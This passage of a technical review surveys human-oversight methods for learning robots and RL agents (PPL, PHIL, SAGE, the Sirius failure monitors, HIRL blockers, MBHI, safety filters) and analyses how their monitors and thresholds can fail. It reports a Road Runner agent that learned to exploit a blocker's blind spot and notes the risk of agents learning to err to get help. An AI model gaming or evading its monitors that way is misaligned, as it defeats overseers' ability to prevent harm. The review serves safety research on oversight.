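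A good correction can also mislead the agent. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined about 40,000 steps in which people controlled a simulated robot, and compared each action with the one the fully trained policy would have taken in the same state. The policy's action generally had a higher estimated value. People and policies both succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two were often just solving the task differently, for example by grasping an object from the left instead of the right. If a person interrupts a sound grasp from the left to make one from the right, PPL would mark the grasp from the left as worse in the current state and in every predicted state.

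Their own method, Q-OIL, treats the person's corrections as hints and imitates them only weakly. It adds a small bonus to the task reward whenever the person is in control, which encourages the agent to explore similar actions. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the task reward determines what the agent learns. Q-OIL doesn't credit the bonus to the actions that led to the takeover, because the agent could then learn to make mistakes to get help. In a test with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined ordinary imitation with reinforcement learning never did. Unlike PPL, however, Q-OIL needs a reward that shows when the task has succeeded.

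The second part of the assumption, that a correction stays right, probably suits steering better than grasping. Closing a gripper even a moment before the ring is between its fingers is useless. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by never copying an action to another state. While the person controls the arm, their system, PHIL, continues to generate a new plan from the policy every half second. It pairs each rejected plan of 30 actions with the 30 actions the arm carried out from the same position. It leaves out the last plan displayed before the person hands back control, because handing it back suggests that the person accepted that plan.

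PHIL therefore has more trustworthy labels than PPL, but it trains only on states the arm visited. It succeeded in 54% of test runs when it learned from early corrections, compared with 40% for imitation on the same corrections. With late corrections, it did slightly worse than imitation, at 31% against 37%. With the mixture of early and late corrections that had worked well for imitation, PHIL's success rate fell to 12%, below the 16% the policy achieved before any corrections.

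Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause of this collapse. It may happen because early and late corrections mark conflicting movements as better in similar-looking states. The result is worrying for any system that combines a forecast with preference training, because a real overseer will notice some dangers early and others late, and so will give both kinds of correction. Cai and colleagues did not vary the timing of takeovers, so it is unclear whether PPL has the same weakness.

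### Weighting corrections by their estimated benefit

If the program could judge each correction, it could learn more from the good ones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built a system called SAGE that does this. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. SAGE then multiplies the imitation loss for each correction by a weight:

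w = exp(Q(s, a_expert) − Q(s, a_agent))

Here a_expert is the correction and a_agent is the action the agent would have taken. The difference between their values is the correction's estimated advantage. If the two actions seem equally good, the weight is 1. If the correction seems one point of reward better, the weight is 2.7, and if it seems one point worse, the weight is 0.37. A poor correction therefore still has some influence, but much less than a good one.

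The weight is only as reliable as the critic, which has the least training data for the unfamiliar states where takeovers tend to happen. The weight also has no upper limit in the formula as written. An advantage of 10 points would give a single correction a weight of about 22,000, and a collision in one of SAGE's experiments subtracts 100 points.

SAGE uses forecasts to decide when to hand control to an expert, not to show anyone where the car is heading. Its world model, made up of several neural networks, also predicts the chance of a safety violation. SAGE combines the expected danger with the model's uncertainty into a "fear" score, and control passes to the expert when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold drops after the world model has predicted badly, so SAGE then hands over control sooner. The design is agent-gated, and the expert may be a person, a set of rules or another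 trained policy.

Like PPL, SAGE trains on predicted states, but it applies the expert's corrections only in states the car actually reached. In predicted states, the policy learns to choose actions with a high estimated reward and low fear. SAGE therefore doesn't assume that a correction stays right in predicted states, but it relies on the critic and the world model instead, and someone has to write a reward function for the critic to learn from.

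Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on 100 simulated traffic scenes based on real recordings, with other cars altered to behave dangerously. SAGE completed 80% of them and collided in 13%. An earlier method that also learns to predict danger completed 64% and collided in 29%. On a small real vehicle driving around indoor obstacles, SAGE succeeded in all 80 trials and HG-DAgger in 70. These tests compared whole systems, so they do not show how much the weighting contributed. The expert in the simulated experiments was a trained policy, which would not have had a person's delays and inconsistencies.

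One trial with the real vehicle shows why an agent should not always copy the expert overseeing it. When a moving obstacle cut across the vehicle's path, the expert stopped abruptly. After several rounds of training, the vehicle learned to steer behind the obstacle and keep going. PPL has no reward, so it cannot determine that such a manoeuvre is better than the expert's.

A critic could also improve PPL's copied labels by estimating the advantage of the person's action in each predicted state. The program could then give the preference pair less weight once that advantage disappears. This would adapt the preference horizon to the situation, making it long for a steady turn and short for closing a gripper. However, the critic would have to be accurate in dangerous states that the agent has never visited.

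## The Sirius robots: a forecast of failure that calls a person

PPL and PHIL both need a person to watch the agent throughout training. A group at the University of Texas at Austin left most of the watching to software in its robot system, Sirius. A program forecasts what a robot arm is about to do, estimates whether it will fail, and calls a person only if it might. The group built this monitor in 2023 and extended it to many tasks in 2024 as Sirius-Fleet.

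The original Sirius, described in *Robot Learning on the Job*, had no monitor, so a single operator watched the arm and took over when it made a mistake or seemed about to. Together, the robot and the operator completed every run. The operator had less to correct after each round of training but still had to watch constantly.

### Takeovers as failure labels

A program that predicts failures normally learns from examples of failure. Sirius had none, because the operator stepped in before any run failed. ThriftyDAgger needs failed runs to estimate risk, and these may be too dangerous or expensive to collect.

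The original Sirius already used the operator's takeovers to locate likely mistakes. The operator reacted about 15 robot actions late, so the 15 actions before each takeover probably include whatever made them step in. Sirius left these actions out of training so that the policy would not copy them, and it gave the operator's corrections half of the total weight in training.

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) used the moments before takeovers as examples of failure. They trained a classifier to sort states into three groups: ordinary robot operation, the lead-up to a takeover, and the takeover itself. Takeovers have their own group because people make corrections in states that look much like the failures they are correcting. Separating corrections from failures made the classifier more accurate.

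These labels record an operator's judgement rather than an accident. In one Sirius-Fleet recording, a person took over first because the gripper was not aimed at the object, then because the arm had paused at the grasp, and then because the arm did not bend down far enough. The robot might have recovered from the pause by itself. The classifier therefore learns when a particular operator would lose confidence in the robot, so it picks up any impatience the operator has and does not learn to flag dangers the operator tends to overlook.

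### From 200 futures to one call

The 2023 monitor works as follows:

1. A neural network compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a short list of numbers, called the latent state.
2. The policy chooses an action from the latent state, and a world model predicts the next latent state. The program repeats this until the forecast reaches ten steps ahead.
3. The world model has a random element, so the program samples 200 such futures.
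4. The program measures how far the predicted states are from the most similar states in human demonstrations. If the average distance is above 0.06, it treats the situation as out-of-distribution and calls a person.
5. Otherwise, the classifier scores the predicted states. If the average failure score is above 0.6, the program flags the current state. It calls a person when it has flagged five of the last ten states, so a single odd prediction does not cause an alarm.

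The robot calls a person (agent-gated), who then watches it and decides whether to take over (human-gated).

Because the policy picks a new action in every predicted state, this forecast avoids the main error in PPL's forecast, which repeats one action for a full second. However, the predicted states are latent, meaning each is a list of numbers, so the operator can't see the predicted failure, such as the arm missing the nut, and has to work out what is wrong by watching the robot.

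On the project page for the 2024 conference version, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2024) report that averaging many futures is less sensitive to noise than predicting a single one, and gives steadier results over time. But an average can hide a serious risk. If the classifier gives 40 of the 200 futures a failure score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the average is 0.2 and the program raises no flag. A one-in-five chance of failure may be acceptable if the robot would drop a coffee pod, but not if it would injure someone.

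Ten steps also seems very short. At the original Sirius's speed it is 1.3 seconds, less than the operator's two-second delay. But the warning can be longer if the labels cover the 15 actions before a takeover, as in the original system. The classifier can then detect trouble 15 steps before a watching operator would act, and the forecast can add ten more. Waiting for five flags delays the call by at least four steps, so it comes at most 21 steps, or 2.8 seconds, before a watching operator would have taken control. Someone busy with another job would have to look up, understand the problem and reach the controls in that time.

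The test tasks tolerated delay. Liu and colleagues note that the tasks involved slow movements and mistakes that a person could easily correct by remote control.

### Three rounds on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two with a real robot arm. Each test had three rounds of deployment, and after each round they retrained the policy and the monitor on all the data collected so far. In the first round a person watched everything, because the classifier had no takeovers to learn from. In the second and third, the monitor decided when to call the person.

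The table shows how often the robot completed the task with human help.

| Task | Setting | Sirius monitor, round 2 | Sirius monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | Simulated | 98.5% | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading | Simulated | 93.2% | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing | Real | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly | Real | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions about the same for both methods, so more frequent corrections don't explain the Sirius monitor's better results. But Sirius got more human attention, because a person watched its whole first round, whereas ThriftyDAgger called for help from the start. Each task also had only one operator, so the monitor was trained on one person's takeovers and tested with the same person, and it may suit that person unusually well.

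Success with help is not enough to judge a monitor, because one that called a person at every step would score highly too. Liu and colleagues therefore also report return on human effort, adapted from earlier research on robot fleets:

Return on human effort = success rate / (1 + H / T)

H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of steps. If H counts the steps under human control, a robot that always succeeds but needs a person for 20% of its steps scores 1 / 1.2 = 0.83, which is lower than the 0.90 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time without help. The Sirius monitor generally scored below ThriftyDAgger in the first round, when people intervened more, and above it in later rounds.

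The formula penalises human work only lightly. A person who did the entire job perfectly would still score 0.5, the same as a robot that worked alone and failed half the time. Like the intervention rate, the formula leaves out time spent watching, so a false alarm doesn't lower the score if the person never touches the controls.

A separate test measured how closely each monitor's alarms matched an operator's judgment. The operator watched every run and intervened on seeing an unsafe state, and Liu and colleagues then ran each monitor on the recordings. They divided the number of steps that both the operator and the monitor marked by the number that at least one of them marked. The Sirius monitor scored 0.28 for nut assembly, 0.32 for threading, 0.21 for coffee pods and 0.26 for gears. ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.04 and 0.20.

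These scores are modest. If the operator and the monitor each marked 15 steps, a score of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only six. Some disagreement is desirable, since a useful alarm starts before the person would have acted, but early alarms cannot explain all of it. The average gap between an alarm and the nearest takeover, measured in both directions, was 24 steps for gears but 89 for nuts. The labels and the forecast together reach only about 25 steps ahead, so in nut assembly many alarms must have been false, or many takeovers must have had no alarm near them.

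A system with imprecise alarms can still have a high success rate. In slow tasks, a person who arrives several seconds early can wait, and one who arrives late can often repair the damage.

### One world model for many tasks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, trained one world model for all the tasks, whereas the 2023 monitor learned a new one for each. The shared model learns to compress camera images, reconstruct them and predict how the compressed versions will change. This needs no human labels, so the model can learn from any recording of a robot at work. Liu and colleagues train it once, and only the policy and the two tests for trouble continue to learn during deployment.

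On five tasks, the shared model's prediction errors were 24% to 63% smaller than those of models trained on one task each, perhaps because some of what a model learns from opening one kind of door applies to other hinges.

The 2023 world model takes the robot's action as an input, but the newer shared model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, predicts from recent images alone. It therefore cannot compare two actions the policy might take next. It also learned from demonstrations, in which tasks mostly go well, so it might predict a normal grasp when the policy is about to do something strange.

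Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 real tasks, again over three rounds, the first of which was fully supervised. With help from five human operators, the robots succeeded in over 95% of runs in both settings. Without help, the policy's success rate rose over the rounds by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arm. The final evaluations used 50 runs for each simulated task and 20 for each real one.

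The alarms matched the operators' takeovers much better on some tasks than on others. Sirius-Fleet scored 99% for placing a coffee mug but 45% for turning off a tap, using a different measure of overlap from the 2023 one. Using both tests for trouble worked better than using either alone in all five tasks examined. The unfamiliarity test alone scored 11% for the tap, presumably because a gripper that narrowly misses the handle looks much like one that reaches it.

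Despite the system's name, these experiments do not show how many robots one person could look after. That number depends on how often two robots call at the same time and on what the second one does while it waits.

### A threshold that seems to run backwards

Sirius-Fleet adjusts its unfamiliarity test as the robot improves. The program groups past states into clusters and measures how far a predicted state is from the nearest cluster's centre. The limit is a percentile, θ. If θ is 90, the limit is the distance within which 90% of a set of validation states fall, and anything further away counts as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues want a higher θ for tasks the robot does well, so that it calls less often, and a lower θ for tasks it does badly. They use the share of steps under human control, p_H, as a sign of how well it is doing:

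θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2 × p_H)

As printed, the formula does the opposite. When people take over less, p_H falls, θ falls with it, and the monitor calls a person more often. The function's graph suggests an explanation, because its horizontal axis shows the robot's share of control, 1 − p_H. If the formula uses that share instead of p_H, it behaves as the text describes.

| Steps under human control | θ as printed | θ using the robot's share |
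|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.4 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 82.3 | 94.2 |
| 0% | 77.5 | 94.5 |

The printed symbol is probably a typo, and the experiments probably used the robot's share. But a developer who copied the printed formula would build a monitor that requested help more often as the robot's need for it fell.

### When fewer takeovers mean less attention

Even the corrected formula treats a fall in takeovers as evidence that the robot has improved, but takeovers also fall when operators get bored and miss mistakes. The monitor would then loosen its limit just when the operator had become less reliable.

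The direct effect is small. If inattention cut the human share from 30% to 10%, θ would rise from 93.3 to 94.2, and the share of validation states that count as unfamiliar would fall from 6.7% to 5.8%. Even if people stopped intervening altogether, θ could not rise above 94.5.

The failure classifier is more vulnerable to mistakes the operator misses. The program retrains it after every round on the latest takeovers, and anything the operator did not interrupt counts as ordinary operation. If the operator misses a mistake, the classifier learns to treat the moments before it as normal. The states around the mistake also enter the clusters, so they look more familiar next time.

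An alert operator cannot fully prevent this, because after the first round people watch only when the monitor calls them. If the monitor fails to call before a mistake, nobody takes over, and the mistake enters the data without a failure label unless someone checks the outcome afterwards. An occasional fully supervised round would catch some of these errors.

Sirius-Fleet already produces a better signal for setting the threshold. After each round, Liu and colleagues measure how often the policy succeeds with no monitor and no help. An operator's attention during deployment does not affect this success rate, so a threshold based on it would loosen only if the robot had improved. The disadvantage is that people have to let the robot fail during the test.

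Cai and colleagues' adaptive trigger for driving agents instead uses a network trained to give a high score when the agent's action differs from the expert's in the same state, and a low score when the two match. The agent asks for help when the score is high. Calls become rarer because the agent agrees with the expert, rather than because the expert has acted less often. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the trained agent succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. But the expert was a neural network, which does not get bored. A tired person's careless corrections would still mislead the trigger, because it is trained on every correction as if it were right.

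### An alarm that nobody can check

Suppose the monitor predicts that the arm will drop a gear, and the operator takes over and inserts the gear. Nobody can tell whether the takeover prevented a failure, because the arm didn't finish the task on its own.

Only some of the monitor's mistakes are therefore visible. If a person answers a call, leaves the controls alone and sees the robot succeed, the alarm was false. If nobody gets a call and the robot fails, the monitor missed the failure. But when a person takes over, the program records the lead-up as a failure whether or not one was coming. An alarm may also make people readier to step in because they expect trouble. False alarms could then produce labels that seem to confirm them, and later rounds of training would strengthen the error.

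The overlap scores do not solve this problem, because they compare the monitor with an operator's judgement, and the operator may also be wrong. A better test would be simple to run in simulation. The program could save the state at each alarm, let the person take over, then return to the saved state and let the robot continue alone. Repeating this for every alarm in nut assembly or threading would show how many of the predicted failures would have happened without the person's help.

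To check a predicted failure on a real robot, someone has to let the robot continue after the alarm. An unrelated team did this in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026). They trained a monitor on successful and failed runs, then recorded its alarms on a two-armed robot without stopping the robot, so they could compare every alarm with the outcome. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that had an alarm and the share of successful runs that had none. It was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs for each task.

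Such a test suits tasks in which failure does little harm, such as crumpling a cloth. Its results apply only to the policy that was running at the time. Sirius retrains its policy after every round, so the alarms would need checking again each time.

ReAP also compares monitoring with and without a forecast, which the Sirius experiments did not do. Liu, Dass and colleagues removed the unfamiliarity test or the failure classifier, but not the forecast, so their results do not show how much the forecast contributed. ReAP has one part that assesses the current images and another that predicts the result of the robot's next actions. In four simulated tests, the balanced accuracy of the two parts never differed by more than two percentage points. Using both gave earlier alarms than using either alone. Much of a monitor's accuracy may therefore come from recognising trouble that is already visible,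 and the forecast may mainly make alarms earlier.

### After Sirius-Fleet

The Sirius robots' success rates are now out of date. Their policies learned from a few dozen demonstrations per task, while ReAP's tests used large pretrained robot policies. Those newer policies still failed in 25% to 50% of the real-world runs, so monitors remain useful. Liu, the lead author of the Sirius papers, lists no new Sirius monitor among her 2025 publications, which cover assisted remote control and selecting training data.

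Among the successors from other groups, *UniIntervene* (2026) changes the most, because a trained recovery policy handles most of the takeovers instead of a person. A takeover is triggered by a lack of progress. A network predicts the result of the robot's next action and estimates how close this brings the task to success. The program then adds up how far progress has fallen short of an expected rate over recent steps, giving older steps less weight and reducing the total when the task is nearly finished. A long stall therefore causes a takeover, but a brief setback need not, such as when the robot lets go of a towel to grip it better.

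The program then searches its records of past interventions for a similar situation and finds a good state that the robot reached later in the same run. The recovery policy steers the robot towards that state. The Sirius monitor also learns from past interventions, but it uses them to decide when to call for help.

On five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under a standard method that relies on human corrections. The trained policies' success rate rose from 81% to 88%, measured over 20 runs per task. The 14.6% excludes steps controlled by the recovery policy, so the drop shows how much human work the system saved but not how often the robot needed help.

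In a test on two of the tasks, removing the prediction of the next state barely changed how well the trigger matched the intervention labels (the score fell from 0.882 to 0.878 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the share of steps that people controlled rose from 11.1% to 15.8%, and the success rate fell from 95% to 90%. The forecast seems to have helped more with the robot's recovery than with deciding when to step in.

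## MBHI: a trained imitation of the overseer checks imagined futures

The Sirius monitor calls a person to make the correction when it predicts trouble. In MBHI, a system for simulated robots, people only label dangers for a few hours at the start. After that, a program that imitates their judgement predicts where the agent's next action leads and replaces the action if it finds danger along the way. MBHI extends the Atari experiment of Saunders and colleagues, in which a program also learned from a person what to block but checked only one action at a time.

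### Four hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). The game runs slowly while a person watches every frame. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The program records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the blocker trains on these records and then permanently replaces the person.

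In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was dying on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that had learned to seek out the bottom of the screen. In Road Runner, agents still died, but the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

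In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the first level and score more points, so the agent gained from any death that an earlier blocker missed. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where the blocker did not detect the danger, and wait for the Coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A person who was still watching would probably have spotted the trick after a few deaths.

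The blocker also has to stay in place. In Pong, agents that received penalties but had no blocker kept entering the forbidden zone at a low rate. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten, because it forgot earlier learning as training continued.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The ratio ρ was low because a new agent keeps trying catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would take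 110 days of human time.

### Better examples from an agent that plans

A blocker may need fewer labels if the agent shows it a wider range of situations. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) collected the labels while the agent acted by model predictive control. In this method, the agent uses a world model to compare sequences of actions, takes only the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new state. Their version generates random sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

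MBHI was tested in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and the other, Island Navigation, with water. After 500 labelled steps in Island Navigation, the blocker trained on the planning agent's data judged 78% of test actions correctly, compared with 57% for one trained on an ordinary agent's data. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%.

The next table shows the number of catastrophes during training, with blockers that had learned from up to 1,000 labelled steps. The planning agent used model predictive control for its first 200 episodes and then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning.

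| Agent | Fire grid, no blocker | Fire grid, blocker | Island, no blocker | Island, blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Planning at first | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

Planning reduced catastrophes even without a blocker, presumably because the agent learned the task sooner and spent less time making mistakes. The Island results also show that test-set accuracy can overstate how well a blocker prevents catastrophes. With 1,000 labelled steps, the planning agent's blocker caught every dangerous action in the test set, but the agent entered the water 22 times. The ordinary agent's blocker caught 96% of dangerous test actions but prevented only about a sixth of the catastrophes. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a blocker can fail in states the agent had not visited when people were labelling.

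### Why checking the next action is not enough

In these grid worlds, an agent beside the water can always step the other way. Saunders and colleagues likewise chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, which they call "locally avoidable". Other mistakes happen long before their consequences. An agent that loses a point in Pong, for example, may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier.

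Momentum creates the same problem over a shorter time. In PuckWorld, one of MBHI's test tasks, the agent steers a sliding puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step. The puck can slow down by at most 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes 0.025 / 0.002 = 12.5 steps, or 13 in practice. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 0.025² / (2 × 0.002), or about 0.16 units.

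Suppose a blocker blocks an action only when it would make the puck hit an obstacle on the next step. At top speed the puck covers 0.025 per step, so the obstacle is at most that far away when the blocker intervenes. Full braking over that distance slows the puck only to about 0.023 per step, so it hits the obstacle at 92% of its top speed. The blocker correctly identifies the dangerous action, but too late for any safe action to replace it.

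In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They point out that when a vehicle is approaching an obstacle, the agent never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

For the puck this limit is 13 steps, but a shorter forecast is enough if the imagined puck keeps going at full speed. It then covers 0.2 in eight steps, so the forecast reaches the obstacle while the real puck still has room to stop. If the agent would brake too gently, the imagined puck takes longer to arrive, so the forecast has to be longer.

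Thomas and colleagues use forecasts to train the policy instead of checking its actions. When an imagined rollout reaches an unsafe state, the agent stays there and loses C points at every later step. If C is large enough, the best policy never takes an action that makes a violation inevitable:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, γ is the factor by which future rewards shrink per step, and H is the longest possible delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.14 if H is 13 and 1.73 if H is 100. A longer delay needs a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before the violation. To extend the guarantee to a learned world model, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model's range of predictions always includes what happens. An engineer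 must also define the unsafe states, whereas MBHI learns them from people.

### How MBHI checks an imagined future

A person could teach a one-step blocker about momentum by objecting earlier, but they would have to judge, for every speed and distance, whether the puck could still stop, and the blocker would need examples of many such combinations. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead have people mark where the dangers are and use world models to predict whether the agent will reach them.

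1. People label states as dangerous or safe. Several blockers train on the labels, and each learns to give a state a danger score between 0 and 1.
2. Several world models learn from the agent's experience to predict the next state.
3. Before the agent acts, the program uses the world models to imagine the states that would follow, up to a fixed horizon.
4. The program averages the blockers' scores for each imagined state and keeps the highest average.
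5. If this number is below a threshold, the agent carries out its action. Otherwise, the program blocks the action and uses model predictive control to choose another.

If B_i is the score from blocker i and ŝ_h is the imagined state h steps ahead, the number compared with the threshold is:

danger = maximum over h of [average over i of B_i(ŝ_h)]

Taking the maximum over time suits collisions because a single moment of contact can do harm, and an average, like the Sirius monitor's, could hide it. But each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If the blockers wrongly flagged 1% of safe states, and their mistakes were independent, a safe ten-step rollout would contain at least one false alarm almost 10% of the time.

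This may be why Xu and colleagues set the threshold very high, at 0.96 or 0.99 depending on the task. The blockers must then be nearly unanimous to stop an action. If four out of five gave a state a score of 1 and the fifth gave it 0.7, the average would be 0.94 and the action would go ahead. Blockers are most likely to disagree about unfamiliar states, so the rule is most permissive in those states. Saunders and colleagues instead recommend starting a new agent with a low threshold, accepting many false alarms, and raising the threshold only until the agent can learn the task.

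The planner should choose a replacement action with a high predicted reward and a low predicted danger. However, the printed formula adds the danger to the reward, which would steer the agent towards obstacles. This is presumably a sign error, so anyone who rebuilds MBHI from the formula would need to subtract the danger instead.

### Five tasks and a few hours of labels

Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on two versions of PuckWorld, a jointed arm called Reacher, and two tasks with a four-legged robot called Ant. MBHI caused fewer catastrophes than the 2017 method and needed less experience to learn. Some of this advantage may come from learning with a world model rather than from the safety check. In the experiment by Prakash and colleagues, planning with a world model cut catastrophes by about half or more, even without a blocker.

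MBHI's horizon was ten steps in both Ant tasks and one version of PuckWorld, eight in Reacher, and one in the other version of PuckWorld. Ten steps is two more than the puck needs in the full-speed calculation, which leaves a small margin for error. Once the agent has room to stop, looking much further ahead would help little, and prediction errors would keep building up. When Thomas and colleagues compared horizons of five and ten steps for simulated walking and running robots, ten worked only slightly better.

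Labelling took three to five hours, about as long as the human phase in the Atari games. It took so little time partly because people labelled only obstacles, which are easy to recognise and dangerous at any speed. But a blocker trained on these labels hasn't learned to intervene when the four-legged robot is about to fall over in an empty space or strain a joint. Even if its forecast showed the fall perfectly, the danger score would stay low.

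### Dangers that appear after the person leaves

An agent reaches new places as it improves, which happened with the Road Runner agent after 16 million frames. In MBHI, the world models can keep learning from new experience, but the blockers learn only from people's labels, so they stop learning when the labelling ends. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the person back for further sessions, or whenever the agent approaches an unfamiliar part of its world.

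There is now some theory about when such a person can leave. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor what to do. The agent's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, so the chances for each step multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

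Plaut and colleagues proved that in general an agent must either keep asking the mentor for advice at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. But the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often if two assumptions hold: the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one.

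In MBHI, the human overseer leaves on a schedule, regardless of what the agent has encountered. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 follow-up, describes an agent that acts alone when its state is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. Such a rule might have caught the Road Runner exploit, because the top of the screen looked quite different from the agent's usual positions.

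Other researchers keep the person throughout training but try to reduce how much they need to intervene. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints while an operator stood by with a foot pedal. Each press starts a takeover and serves as a label. A world model learns to predict the chance of a takeover at the next step, and the policy learns to avoid actions that make one likely. By the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps, compared with 11.3% without the world model. The trained hand then succeeded alone in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 without the world model.

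These labels never go out of date during training but, as with the first Sirius monitor, they reflect one operator's judgement. Yin and colleagues trained only once per task and method, and they warn that a more cautious operator might require recalibration. They also limited the forecast to a single step because errors built up too quickly in longer ones. One step may be enough if the operator steps in early, since the labels then already include some of the operator's foresight.

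People could also judge imagined videos before the agent acts at all, which would let them label dangers no agent has yet encountered.

### The rescue depends on the same forecast

MBHI has a second weakness, which complete labels would not fix. It uses the same world models to predict danger and to plan the replacement action, so one error can make both wrong. Suppose the surface is slippery and the models predict that the puck can slow by 0.003 per step, when it can slow by only 0.002. They would predict a stopping distance of 0.10 instead of 0.16. The models would then predict a safe stop, but a planner that braked as late as they allowed would hit the obstacle at 58% of top speed.

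MBHI uses several world models, and disagreement among such models can reveal some errors. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model for a simulated car without any examples of the car entering one of the forbidden areas. When the model had to simulate the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their system, UNISafe, trains several extra predictors and treats an imagined step as a failure if they disagree too much. A fallback policy learns to avoid these steps as well as known failures.

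Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8% because the filter sometimes stopped the arm from finishing.

Models that learn from the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car go 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's predictors still made similar predictions, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes a moment later. When recent errors are large, their filter considers a wider range of possible next states and bases its action on the most dangerous one.

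Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, while feeding the world model out-of-date camera images. The filter saved many of the throws that would otherwise have missed, twice as many as the best earlier filter. But it can react only after detecting an error, so it gives no protection if the first bad prediction is disastrous. Its fallback policy was also trained inside the original world model, so the filter may brake sooner on a slippery surface without having learned how to brake there.

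Taking the replacement action from another source would remove this dependence. *UniIntervene++* has two such sources for a real robot arm. One steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the other runs a programmed sequence of movements based on the estimated positions of objects. Neither relies on a learned forecast, but either can fail, for example if an object's position is estimated wrongly from the camera image.

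The program that chooses between these sources and the policy also keeps learning as the policy improves. At intervals it lets the policy work unassisted for a set number of steps. These periods grow longer if the policy repeatedly keeps up with the demonstration and shorter after a safety problem. A person still had to be ready to stop the arm, but across five tasks people controlled 0.77% of training, compared with 54% under a standard method that relies on human corrections. The average success rate rose from 84% to 90%.

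## ReQueST and RoboPocket: judging forecasts before the agent acts at all

MBHI's blockers learn only about dangers that came up while the agent was acting and a person was labelling. Two other systems let a person respond to a forecast while no agent is acting, so a bad plan harms nobody during teaching. ReQueST trains agents in games and simulated worlds, and RoboPocket teaches robot arms with a phone.

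ReQueST's world model predicts both the agent's movements and its surroundings, while RoboPocket shows only the policy's planned movements, drawn over a live camera view of the real room.

### Asking about futures that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It trains a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate what the agent does. The method has four steps:

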